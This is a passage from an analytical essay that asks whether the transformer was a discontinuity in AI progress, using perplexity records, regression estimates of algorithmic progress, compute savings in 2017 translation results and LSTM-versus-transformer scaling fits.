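| March 2018 | LSTM with an added memory mechanism | 29.2 |
| September 2018 | Transformer | 18.7 |
| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 |
| June 2019 | Transformer-XL with further training | 17.4 |
| November 2019 | Compressive Transformer | 17.1 |

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) set the record of 33.0 in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) lists the 29.2 result and reports the first transformer record, 18.7. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (2022) lists Transformer-XL at 18.3, and *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) reports the final figure.

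AI Impacts' formula expresses the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Between December 2016 and March 2018, the record perplexity fell from 37.2 to 29.2, or by 0.194 a year in log perplexity. The drop from 29.2 to 18.7 was 0.446 in log perplexity, or 2.3 years of progress at that rate. That drop took half a year, so the transformer was 1.8 years ahead of the trend.

This figure is fragile because the earlier trend covers only 15 months. The next table repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices.

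| Calculation | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---:|
| Log scale, as above | 1.8 |
| Linear scale | 1.1 |
| Log scale, without the 29.2 result | 5.4 |
| Log scale, transformer with shorter context (20.5) | 1.3 |
| Log scale, transformer with shorter context and simpler word vectors (24.9) | 0.3 |

The last two rows use weaker versions of the transformer that Baevski and Auli also tested. Their record model had at least 2,560 earlier tokens available for most predictions. When they gave it separate blocks of 512 tokens, perplexity rose to 20.5. Their model also gave common words longer vectors than rare ones. Earlier researchers had done this at the output, where a network predicts words, and Baevski and Auli extended it to the input. With vectors of one length throughout, the transformer scored 24.9, barely ahead of the trend, but this comparison is unfair to it because Merity and colleagues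 had also used a special output layer for the large vocabulary. With variable-length vectors at the output only, the transformer scored 22.2 and was 0.9 years ahead. Much of the apparent jump therefore came from improvements that were used with the transformer but were not part of its basic design.

None of these figures is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but that threshold is very hard to reach when progress is measured by perplexity. On a log scale, a ten-year discontinuity in September 2018 would have required a perplexity of about 3.8. On a linear scale it was impossible, because the earlier trend would have reached 1, the lowest possible perplexity, in less than five years. Comparing the transformer with other advances on similar benchmarks is more informative. A lead of 1.8 years is about the same as the one recurrent networks built up on Penn Treebank during 2016, although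 that took several papers rather than one.

The fourth step, comparing slopes, gives no clear answer either. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell by 18% a year before the first transformer record, and by only about 7% a year from then until November 2019. But if the later period includes the jump, log perplexity fell about 1.7 times as fast from March 2018 onwards as it had before.

All these models trained only on the WikiText-103 training set. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes a much larger transformer that also trained on other text. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* reports that this model reached a perplexity of 10.7 after training on 170 gigabytes of text, but warns that parts of the test set may have leaked into such large training sets. If this result counts, perplexity fell by 43% in the year after the first transformer record. The restriction to one training set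 matters because even WikiText-103 is small for a transformer. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* notes that models need strong regularization to avoid severe overfitting on it.

### More compute and a late start

The record models also differed in how much compute they used. Merity and colleagues trained theirs for 12 hours on one graphics processor. Baevski and Auli trained theirs for 67 hours on eight processors of the same generation, using about 45 times as many processor-hours. Hardware had mattered before the transformer too, as two versions of the convolutional design scored 44.9 with one processor and 37.2 with four. The record doesn't show how a recurrent network would have scored with 45 times the processor time, so the 1.8 years measure the combined effect of the transformer, the other improvements and the extra compute.

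The result is similar on a third, larger benchmark, Billion Word. Its 768 million training words are in separate sentences, so a transformer has no long context to exploit. Baevski and Auli lowered the single-model record from 28.0 to 23.0, about a year ahead of the trend set by the two preceding records, from early 2016 and early 2017. A combination of more than ten models, mostly LSTMs, had already reached 23.7 in 2016.

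The year 2017 is also too early to look for a break in language modelling. "Attention Is All You Need" appeared that June, but it was about translation, and the first transformer record on WikiText-103 came 15 months later. In June 2017, WikiText-103 was less than a year old and had no established trend against which to measure a break well.

### A statistical model of 231 language models

Records include only the best result at each date. Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to many results, including those that set no record, and tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they knew the perplexity, date, number of parameters and size of the training dataset. The perplexities were measured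 on Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, a smaller version of WikiText-103.

Their starting point is a scaling law with separate terms for parameters N and data D. They then assume that better methods make each parameter and each word of data worth more every year, as if the model were larger and had more text:

L = E + A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter and data efficiency, and α and β are the scaling exponents. Ho and colleagues find the values that best predict the 231 losses. If two models have the same N and D but the newer one has a lower loss, the difference counts as algorithmic progress in the fit. They usually set E to zero because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they let A and B differ between benchmarks.

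Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the growth rates add. The central estimates are g = 0.06 and h = 0.90, so effective compute grows at 0.96 a year and doubles every 0.693/0.96 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues resampled their data and obtained a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months. The data do not determine g and h separately. When one estimate rises, the other falls, and only their combined effect is statistically significant.

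Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model and tested each on results left out of the fit. The preferred model explained about 91% of the variation. In the version of the paper published later in 2024, they revised that model's halving time to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. They kept eight months as the headline figure, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months that also covers other versions of the model.

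At this rate, better methods from 2014 to 2023 would have had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so Ho and colleagues concluded that scale contributed more than better methods. They warned that none of their data directly show a gain that large.

### The before-and-after test

The basic model assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so it can't detect a break. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted another version in which the rate could change at the start of a chosen year. They repeated this for every year from 2016 to 2020.

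With a cutoff at the start of 2017, progress was much faster after the cutoff than before it. For the other years, progress was also faster after the cutoff, but usually only slightly. Ho and colleagues concluded that this was not strong evidence of a drastic speedup. They also called the test "under-powered", meaning that it could easily miss a smaller speedup.

The 2017 result is weak evidence for a change caused by the transformer. Ho and colleagues had few models from before 2017, so the earlier rate is uncertain, and one of the five cutoffs tested may stand out by chance. The timing is also wrong, because the earliest decoder-only transformer in their dataset is Baevski and Auli's model from September 2018. A cutoff at the start of 2017 therefore puts more than a year and a half of recurrent models into the later group, including those that sped up progress on Penn Treebank. If the transformer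 had caused the change, cutoffs in 2018 and 2019 should have shown it more clearly.

In a summary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, joint lead author Tamay Besiroglu said he thought algorithmic progress had continued at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster, making algorithms seem less important by comparison.

### Estimating the transformer's gain

Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution. They multiplied the predicted loss by an extra factor for the 103 transformers in their data but not for the 127 other models. From the fit, they estimated that transformers had a 4.6% lower loss than other models with the same date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

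In this model the loss falls slowly with scale, so lowering it by 4.6% takes a lot of extra compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. If compute needs halve every 8.4 months, a gain of 7.2 equals 2.85 halvings, or two years of algorithmic progress. The ends of the interval correspond to about 1.2 and 3.9 years. In the published version, Ho and colleagues raised the estimate to 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, but still described it as nearly two years of progress.

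This roughly agrees with the 1.8 years from WikiText-103, but the record calculation includes the effect of extra compute, while the statistical model is meant to remove it. The two estimates also share data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement between pairs of models came from scale and how much from better methods. They attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and Baevski and Auli's transformer to more parameters and about 21% to better methods. But this calculation uses the basic model, which has no transformer term and spreads algorithmic progress evenly over time, so it can't show whether the transformer contributed more than two ordinary years of progress would have.

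Differences in testing add more uncertainty. In one case, switching an LSTM from whole words to pieces of words lowered its perplexity by about 30%, while Ho and colleagues estimated that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. *Megatron-LM* converts between the two kinds of score by dividing the total loss over all the pieces by the original number of words, but this doesn't remove the advantage of using pieces. Many researchers made the switch around the time of the first GPT models, so Ho and colleagues noted that it could exaggerate progress in the period when transformers took over. Models also began to use longer contexts. By a rough calculation, the yearly improvement from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as that from better algorithms, and Ho and colleagues did not control for it when they estimated the transformer's gain.

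### Reading the curve as smooth

Several people in online debates have looked at these trends and seen no break. One commenter doubted that the transformer made much difference to text prediction, because progress on Penn Treebank was roughly smooth from 2014 and continued at about the same rate through 2018. The commenter allowed that progress might have been faster after 2017, but said that the pace before 2013 did not look radically slower. This describes the curve fairly, but recurrent networks set the records from 2014 to 2017, so the curve is mostly evidence that LSTMs were still improving when the transformer appeared.

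In 2025, readers of an essay on the future of AI had a similar argument. One said the move from simple neural networks to transformers was clearly not continuous, and that language models had no smooth scaling laws before the transformer. Another replied that research from December 2017 had already found such laws for LSTMs. The second reader added that attention was three years older than the transformer, and that the 2017 design combined several ideas. This reader thought neural machine translation was a better example of a sharp change, because in 2014 it quickly overtook systems that worked in a completely different way.

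A third reader said that a graph of perplexity over time shows basically no jump when transformers arrive, only a possible change in slope, which might come from a change in how the graph measured performance. According to this reader, transformers made better use of the compute that people had begun to add shortly before, and this encouraged further investment. The reader estimated that the slope changed by less than a factor of two compared with a line through the best LSTMs up to 2016. This was an argument against a forecast in which a single new design leads to an AI takeover within a year, which would require a change of about a factor of eight.

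The estimate of less than two times is consistent with the estimate of 1.7 times on WikiText-103, but both depend on short, noisy series. The first estimate also covers total progress, including growth in compute. If the transformer attracted investment, it caused some of that growth, and a calculation that removes all of that growth will understate the transformer's importance. Ho and colleagues made the same point about their estimate of 7.2.

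The reply to this reader was that smooth performance doesn't imply smooth changes in design. Cars, for example, replaced horses but weren't developed by improving them. As Christiano had suggested, a new approach may start out worse than the old one, so the curve of best results can stay smooth while the underlying technology changes completely. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects future AI to be a modified version of today's. But anyone who makes it concedes that a forecaster who only wanted to predict performance could have relied on the trend.

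### Weaknesses of the statistical evidence

The main difficulty in all these data is that better methods and larger scale arrived together. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it hard to separate the contribution of methods from that of scale. To check the trend without transformers, they fitted only the other models and got a halving time of 8.8 months. This tells us almost nothing, because the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that methods were getting worse.

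Another weakness is that the transformer term assumes nearly the same gain at every scale. The estimated gain is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and it varies so little because the model lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. If the gain grows with compute, as later experiments suggest, a single estimate will be too high for small models and too low for large ones. Ho and colleagues also tested a version with different scaling exponents for transformers and other models. It predicted held-out results slightly less well than the preferred version, but the difference was too small to show which version is right.

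Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how a scale-dependent improvement can also distort the yearly rate. If a new design has a better scaling exponent and researchers then train larger models every year without any further ideas, each year's models will show a larger saving over the old design. This growing saving may appear in a statistical model as steady algorithmic progress, so a single change in 2017 could look like a smooth trend over the following years.

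Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more basic objection that Ho and colleagues assume everyone has equally good methods in a given year. Some laboratories are ahead of others, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. The statistical model has no measure of these differences in quality, so it may attribute their effects to scale or to time.

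If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let laboratories use less data, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautioned that the exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

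Whitfill also compared the scaling exponent for data with experiments that hold the method fixed. The experiments give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so a first-pass calculation suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate about ninefold and that the halving time is around six years instead of eight months. They had noticed the discrepancy and thought it came from the range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill agreed that it could have many explanations besides selection. Anson Ho, the other joint lead author, later wrote in the Epoch AI article that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

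The halving time and the transformer's gain depend on the same exponents, so an error that scales all the exponents equally changes the estimate in years less than it changes either one. If the exponents are all nine times too small, the trend slows to one halving every six years, but the gain also shrinks from 7.2 to about 1.2, which still equals about two years of progress. Using the slower trend without correcting the gain would give about 17 years, well above AI Impacts' threshold.

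Selection could still bias the result in another way. If the laboratories that adopted transformers first also had better data or more careful tuning, the transformer term would include those advantages. One remedy Whitfill suggests is to run experiments that assign the method or the compute at random. Another is to look for events that changed how much compute laboratories used but not how good their methods were.

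## Reading the compute saving from the original translation results

Language-model records mix the effect of the transformer with that of extra compute. The 2017 translation experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Vaswani and colleagues listed an estimate of training compute next to each BLEU score. Christiano used those results to estimate that the transformer cut training compute by a factor of about 100 for German and 10 for French. Other estimates from the same results range from no reduction to a factor of more than 300.

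### Scores and training costs

These are the main results:

| System | German BLEU | German FLOP | French BLEU | French FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
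| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT was Google's 2016 translation system, built from LSTMs with soft attention. ConvS2S is a convolutional network, which combines each position with its neighbours and can process all positions at once. The mixture-of-experts system adds a large set of small networks, called experts, to an LSTM translator and sends each token through only a few of them. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

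The big transformer's French score is uncertain. Vaswani and colleagues report it as 41.8 in their abstract and results table, but as 41.0 in their discussion of the results.

The compute figures are rough too, because they rest on assumed chip speeds, which range from 2.8 to 9.5 trillion operations per second. The base transformer trained for 12 hours on eight of the fastest chips, which gives 43,200 × 8 × 9.5 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 6 × N × D rule gives only about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, each with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. Source tokens pass through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, so each pair uses roughly all the parameters once, and 2.5 billion pairs take about 6 × 65 million × 2.5 billion FLOP. The lower estimate suggests that the chips ran at about 30% of the assumed speed.

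This error cancels out of a ratio if the older systems' chips fell short of the assumed speed by the same proportion, but LSTMs tend to use parallel hardware less well. If GNMT's chips ran at 15% of the assumed speed, the table would show twice the transformer's actual saving in operations, though the saving in processor time would still be real.

### From the table to a ratio

The simplest estimate of the saving is an older system's compute divided by the transformer's. This makes sense only if the transformer scored at least as well. The result is then a minimum, because the transformer would have needed less compute just to match the older score.

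For German, the base transformer beat every earlier system and used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The GNMT ensemble used 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 55 times as much. For French, the base model scored below all the older systems, so the comparison has to use the big transformer, which used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ConvS2S ensemble used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 52 times as much.

| Earlier system | Saving, German (base) | Saving, French (big) |
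|---|---:|---:|
| GNMT ensemble | 55 | 48 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 23 | 52 |
| GNMT | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| ConvS2S | 2.9 | 6.5 |

Christiano didn't explain how he got his figures. His 100 for German may be the ratio of 55 rounded to the nearest power of ten. His 10 for French lies between the ratios for single models and those for ensembles. If the true French score was 41.0, the big transformer scored lower than both ensembles, and only the single-model ratios are valid.

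Yudkowsky told Christiano that a surprising claim in a paper is worth checking, even though this one helped Yudkowsky's side of the argument. A commenter on the published conversation then checked the claim and concluded that the table only weakly supported a saving of 10 to 100 times.

### The cost of an ensemble

The commenter's main objection was that the earlier records came from ensembles, which use compute inefficiently. Each ensemble in the table took about eight times as much compute to train as the single model. Ensembling raised GNMT's score by 1.7 BLEU in German and 1.2 in French, and ConvS2S's by 1.2 and 0.8. These gains are small for the compute used because each copy separately learns much of what the others learn.

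Comparing the transformer with an ensemble inflates the apparent saving. The German ratio of 55 is the product of two factors. The GNMT ensemble took 7.8 times as much compute to train as a single GNMT, and the single GNMT took 7.0 times as much as the base transformer. Only the second factor compares one trained network with another. The transformer scores also relied on a substitute for an ensemble that needs little extra compute. Vaswani and colleagues averaged the parameters saved at five points near the end of one training run for the base model, and at 20 points for the big one.

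But leaving out ensembles could understate the transformer's compute saving. If larger LSTMs had brought little improvement, an ensemble may have been the best use of extra compute. The commenter didn't know whether anyone had rigorously compared the two options, and said the case against the large savings would be much weaker if ensembling older models worked better than enlarging them.

The mixture-of-experts system is some evidence that researchers had a better option than the GNMT ensemble. It used about a ninth of the ensemble's compute in both languages, and scored within 0.3 BLEU of it in German and 0.6 lower in French. It appeared in January 2017, so by the time the transformer arrived, recurrent translation systems no longer needed an ensemble to get most of this improvement.

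### Diminishing returns and the two languages

A single compute ratio doesn't account for the transformer's higher score. Dividing BLEU by compute includes quality but produces strange results, because each additional point of BLEU takes more compute than the last. For translation into German, the base transformer gets 6.7 times as much BLEU per FLOP as the big one, although both have the same design and the big one translates better.

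BLEU per FLOP favours whichever system is smaller. By this measure, the big transformer is slightly worse than the mixture-of-experts LSTM in German, with a ratio of 0.95, which produces the "no speedup" result. In French, the base transformer appears 40 times as efficient as GNMT, even though it scores 1.8 BLEU points lower.

The commenter also tried to compare what each design gained from additional compute. The table has no larger versions of the older systems, so the calculation compares the step from the base to the big transformer with the step from a single older model to an ensemble. The transformer's step cost 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With GNMT as the older system, the results are:

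| | German | French |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLEU gained by the larger transformer | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| BLEU gained by the GNMT ensemble | 1.7 | 1.24 |
| Extra compute for the ensemble, relative to the transformer's step | 8.0 | 49 |
| Ratio of BLEU gained per extra FLOP | 5.2 | 145 |

With the other systems, the French ratio ranges from 110 to about 240. The commenter reported about 5 for German and 100 to 300 for French.

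These numbers are not compute-equivalent gains. Most of the French ratio comes from the factor of 49, which reflects how much compute each team was already using. When returns diminish, any method gains more per FLOP at a small scale than at a large one. If a method gains two BLEU points with every tenfold increase in compute, its gain per FLOP is 100 times higher at 10¹⁸ FLOP than at 10²⁰, even though the method is the same. The comparison also sets a larger model against an ensemble, and enlarging a model may have very different returns from ensembling. In German, the ensemble gained more than the larger transformer did for a similar proportional increase in compute.

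The estimated saving differs between German and French in every calculation, and which language shows the larger saving depends on the method. Christiano found a much larger saving in German, while the commenter's last calculation found a much larger one in French. The French training set had 36 million sentence pairs and the German one only 4.5 million. GNMT used about six times as much compute for French as for German, and ConvS2S about 16 times as much, while Vaswani and colleagues used the same training time for both languages. Their base model set a record in German but was too small or too briefly trained to compete in French.

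### Measuring the saving at equal quality

A better comparison uses the point in training when the transformer reached the older system's score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, made this comparison for English-to-French translation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using training progress data from one of the transformer's inventors. They wanted to know how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling.

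The big transformer reached GNMT's score about 68% of the way through its training, so the saving was

1.4 × 10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

Their appendix attributes the 68% to the base model, but the compute figure is for the big model, and the base model did not match GNMT on French translation.

They also compared the transformer with a 2014 sequence-to-sequence translator, which used LSTMs without soft attention and needed about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The base transformer matched it after about 20% of its training:

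4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

The 61-fold saving reflects three years of progress in translation, including soft attention, which arrived in 2014, and everything else researchers learned before 2017. Much of that progress would have happened without the transformer, so the figure is a poor measure of the transformer's own contribution. For comparison, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 in seven years.

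The ninefold figure comes from a much closer baseline, but it is also biased, because it counts the transformer's training only until it matches GNMT but counts all of GNMT's training. Long training runs often use much of their compute on a small final improvement. In the image experiments, AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the data and 79.1% after 90. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes, they would have measured a 30-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one. If GNMT also came close to its final score two-thirds of the way through training, a fairer figure for the transformer would be about sixfold.

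Neither method can measure the saving at the transformer's best German score, 28.4, because no earlier system had reached it and there is no older compute figure to compare with the transformer's. Hernandez and Brown thought this was a general weakness of their approach, which misses the gains that make a new level of performance possible. They suggested estimating such gains by extending scaling laws for the older methods.

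### BLEU records in years of earlier progress

The next table also applies AI Impacts' measure directly to the BLEU records. It compares the big transformer's scores of 28.4 and 41.8 with a linear trend between the first and last records before the transformer. That trend is very short, since the systems that Vaswani and colleagues list date from June 2016 to May 2017.

| Records included | Earlier trend | Transformer's lead in years |
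|---|---|---:|
| German, single models | 24.6 (September 2016) to 26.03 (January 2017) | 0.1 |
| French, single models | 39.2 (June 2016) to 40.56 (January 2017) | 0.1 |
| German, including ensembles | 26.30 (September 2016) to 26.36 (May 2017) | 22.6 |
| French, including ensembles | 40.4 (June 2016) to 41.29 (May 2017) | 0.4 |

For translation into German, the single-model record rose 1.43 points in the four months before the transformer, a rate of 4.3 points a year. The transformer added 2.37 points, or 0.55 years of progress at that rate. It came five months after the previous record, so its lead was about seven weeks.

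The 22.6-year lead would count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but it is calculated from a trend of just 0.06 BLEU in eight months. Vaswani and colleagues described two versions of their model as nearly identical when their scores differed by 0.1 BLEU, so a rise of 0.06 is too small to establish a rate. If the ConvS2S ensemble had scored 0.2 points higher, the lead would have been about four and a half years. The French results are also sensitive to the exact score. With a score of 41.0, the transformer would be about three months behind the single-model trend, and it would not have set a record if ensembles are counted.

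If the transformer's advantage was the same at both levels of quality that Hernandez and Brown tested, the compute savings imply that older methods became 6.8 times (61/9) more efficient in the two years between the 2014 translator and GNMT. The compute needed would have halved about every 8.7 months, and at that rate a ninefold saving would take 28 months. The transformer came nine months after GNMT, so it was about a year and a half ahead of the trend. This is close to the estimates of nearly two years from language modelling, but it rests on only three systems and an untested assumption.

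### Choosing the baseline

The right baseline depends on what the ratio is for:

| Purpose | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of beating the best published result of any kind | ConvS2S ensemble | At least 23 times (German) or 52 times (French, if the score was 41.8) |
| Advantage over the best single recurrent system | Mixture-of-experts LSTM | At least 6 times (German) or 5 times (French) |
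| Advantage over a standard LSTM system at equal quality | GNMT | About 9 times (French) |
| Progress of translation research since 2014 | Sequence-to-sequence LSTM | About 61 times (French) |

The ensemble figures matter to a company that wants the best translations and would otherwise have to train several models and run all of them on each sentence. To judge how much better the transformer's design was, we should compare it with a recent single model at equal translation quality. That comparison supports a saving of roughly five to nine times, which is still above Christiano's fourfold threshold, but by a far smaller margin than he thought.

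Even this saving came partly from training techniques that would have worked with other designs. Label smoothing alone added 0.5 BLEU on the German development data, while the base transformer beat the mixture-of-experts LSTM by only 1.3 BLEU on the test data. An LSTM trained with the same techniques would be a stricter baseline, and Google researchers built one, RNMT+, in 2018.

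## Measuring how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with compute

The 2017 translation results measure the transformer's compute saving at only one or two budgets, against systems that also differed from it in other ways. If the saving is the same at every scale, the transformer was worth a fixed number of years of progress, but if it grows with compute, the transformer became more valuable each year as budgets rose, and the benchmark scores of 2017 and 2018 show only the early part of its benefit. Researchers have tested this by training both designs at many sizes under the same conditions.

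### Setting up the comparison

The researcher trains LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same data and records the loss and compute of each run. The lowest loss each design reaches at each level of compute forms its compute-optimal frontier, which excludes models that were too large or too small for their compute. The researcher then fits the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−a) to each frontier, where L is loss, C is compute, and the irreducible loss E is the same for both designs. Comparing the compute each design needs to reach the same loss, at several losses, shows how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

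The frontier is accurate only if the models used to draw it were trained well. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, may suit small LSTMs but not large ones. The LSTM curve would then flatten, and the researcher could mistake poor tuning for a limit of the design. A poor balance between the number of layers and their width can cause the same mistake. Any error in the slope also leads to larger prediction errors when the researcher extends the curve to much larger compute budgets.

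### Early results on text and speech

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web text as their transformers, with the same 1,024-token context. They compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the table that stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. We would expect this if information fades as it passes through an LSTM's memory updates. The gap therefore depends on the length of the text as well as on compute.

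Branwen's 2021 argument that LSTMs gain little beyond 100 million parameters was based on this evidence. But comparing designs by parameter count doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because it doesn't show how much compute each design needs when its size and training time are chosen to suit the compute budget.

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, made the comparison by compute, using speech. Their models listened to voice commands recorded in people's homes and predicted the next ten slices of sound, each a hundredth of a second long. The loss was the difference between the predicted and actual sound, so its values are not comparable with losses on text. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306, but at different speeds:

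| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scaling exponent | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Fall in reducible loss when compute doubles | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 63.5 times | 33.7 times |

LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to become more efficient as models grew. With these exponents, every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute doubles the transformer's gain.

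Branwen extended these slopes to the scale of GPT-3, which used about 36,400 times as much compute as the largest speech models. That increase would shrink a transformer's reducible loss to 36,400^(−0.197), or about 0.127, of its starting value. An LSTM would need 6.38 times as much compute as the transformer to achieve the same proportional reduction. The calculation assumes that the two designs start out equal, so it measures only how much the gap would widen as compute increased.

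Branwen considered 6.38 a lower bound for language because the speech models had already reached a loss of about 0.32, so close to the floor that the task was too easy to show the full difference. Being close to the floor doesn't by itself reduce the compute ratio, which depends on the exponents, but it does make the exponents hard to measure. Droppo and Elibol estimated the floor at 0.306, but at 0.316 when they used models trained for longer. At a loss of 0.32, the reducible loss is 0.014 with the lower estimate and 0.004 with the higher one.

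### Studies that found a common exponent

Other experiments seemed to show that a model's design hardly affects its exponent. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained language models on between 0.1% and 40% of the Billion Word dataset and looked for the best model size at each amount of text. They tested two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design. All three had almost exactly the same data exponent, 0.0656. Four-layer LSTMs had a loss about 1.5% higher than two-layer ones, but improved at the same relative rate with more text. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the loss curve without making it steeper. But all these language models were recurrent, so the experiment didn't test whether removing recurrence changes the exponent.

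In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences, including a transformer and a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. The same data exponent, 0.285, fitted both. Their fitted constants imply that the hybrid needed only about 8% more data to match the transformer when data was the limiting factor. But half of the hybrid was a transformer, and Bansal and colleagues cautioned that very different designs might not share an exponent.

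Both studies varied the amount of data, while the compute-equivalent gain depends on how the loss falls with compute. More compute pays for more parameters as well as more data. If the reducible loss is A/N^α + B/D^β, and the researcher divides compute between parameters N and data D in the best way, the compute exponent is

a = αβ / (α + β)

Suppose two designs both have a data exponent β of 0.3, but their parameter exponents α are 0.3 and 0.15. Their compute exponents are then 0.15 and 0.10. An LSTM could therefore benefit as much from extra text as a transformer and still fall further behind as compute grows, because it benefits less from extra parameters.

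### An experiment with small language models

Gundlach and colleagues measured compute exponents by training three designs on C4, a large collection of text from web pages, with the same tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The LSTM had one layer and no attention, and most of its settings came from a strong 2017 recipe. The "modern" transformer had several later improvements. The "historical" transformer used older versions of four of these: the activation function in the feed-forward network, the normalization, the position markers and the learning-rate schedule.

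They varied model width to get transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short trial runs, then fitted a curve to predict the best rate for every model size. Each full run used 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, to make sure it passed the point where that model size was the most efficient.

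They set the irreducible loss to 1.9 for all three designs and obtained these fits:

| Design | Scaling exponent a | Coefficient A | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Historical transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the modern transformer's. To get the same 19% reduction, an LSTM's compute has to increase about 24-fold. This is evidence for a change in rate, one of the four questions from the 2021 debate, because the same growth in compute produces faster progress after the switch to transformers.

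The two transformers have similar exponents, and replacing the Adam optimizer, which is normally used to adjust a transformer's parameters, with a simpler one made little difference to the slope. These later improvements added little in total. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the four changes between the historical and modern transformers separately, the gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but making all four changes at once gave a factor of only 1.33. They compared this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one improvement from a modern transformer can likewise exaggerate its contribution.

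The LSTM curve is also straight over the tested range, with no sign of a plateau. This doesn't settle Branwen's claim about 100 million parameters, because the largest LSTM had only a fifth as many.

### Calculating the gain from the fits

At a loss of 5.3, Gundlach and colleagues report that the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a loss of 4.4, they report a gain of 29. The published fits let us calculate the gain at other scales too:

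- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example, the LSTM reaches a loss of 4.02. The transformer reaches the same loss with about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the gain is 49. In general, if the LSTM uses C FLOP, the gain is

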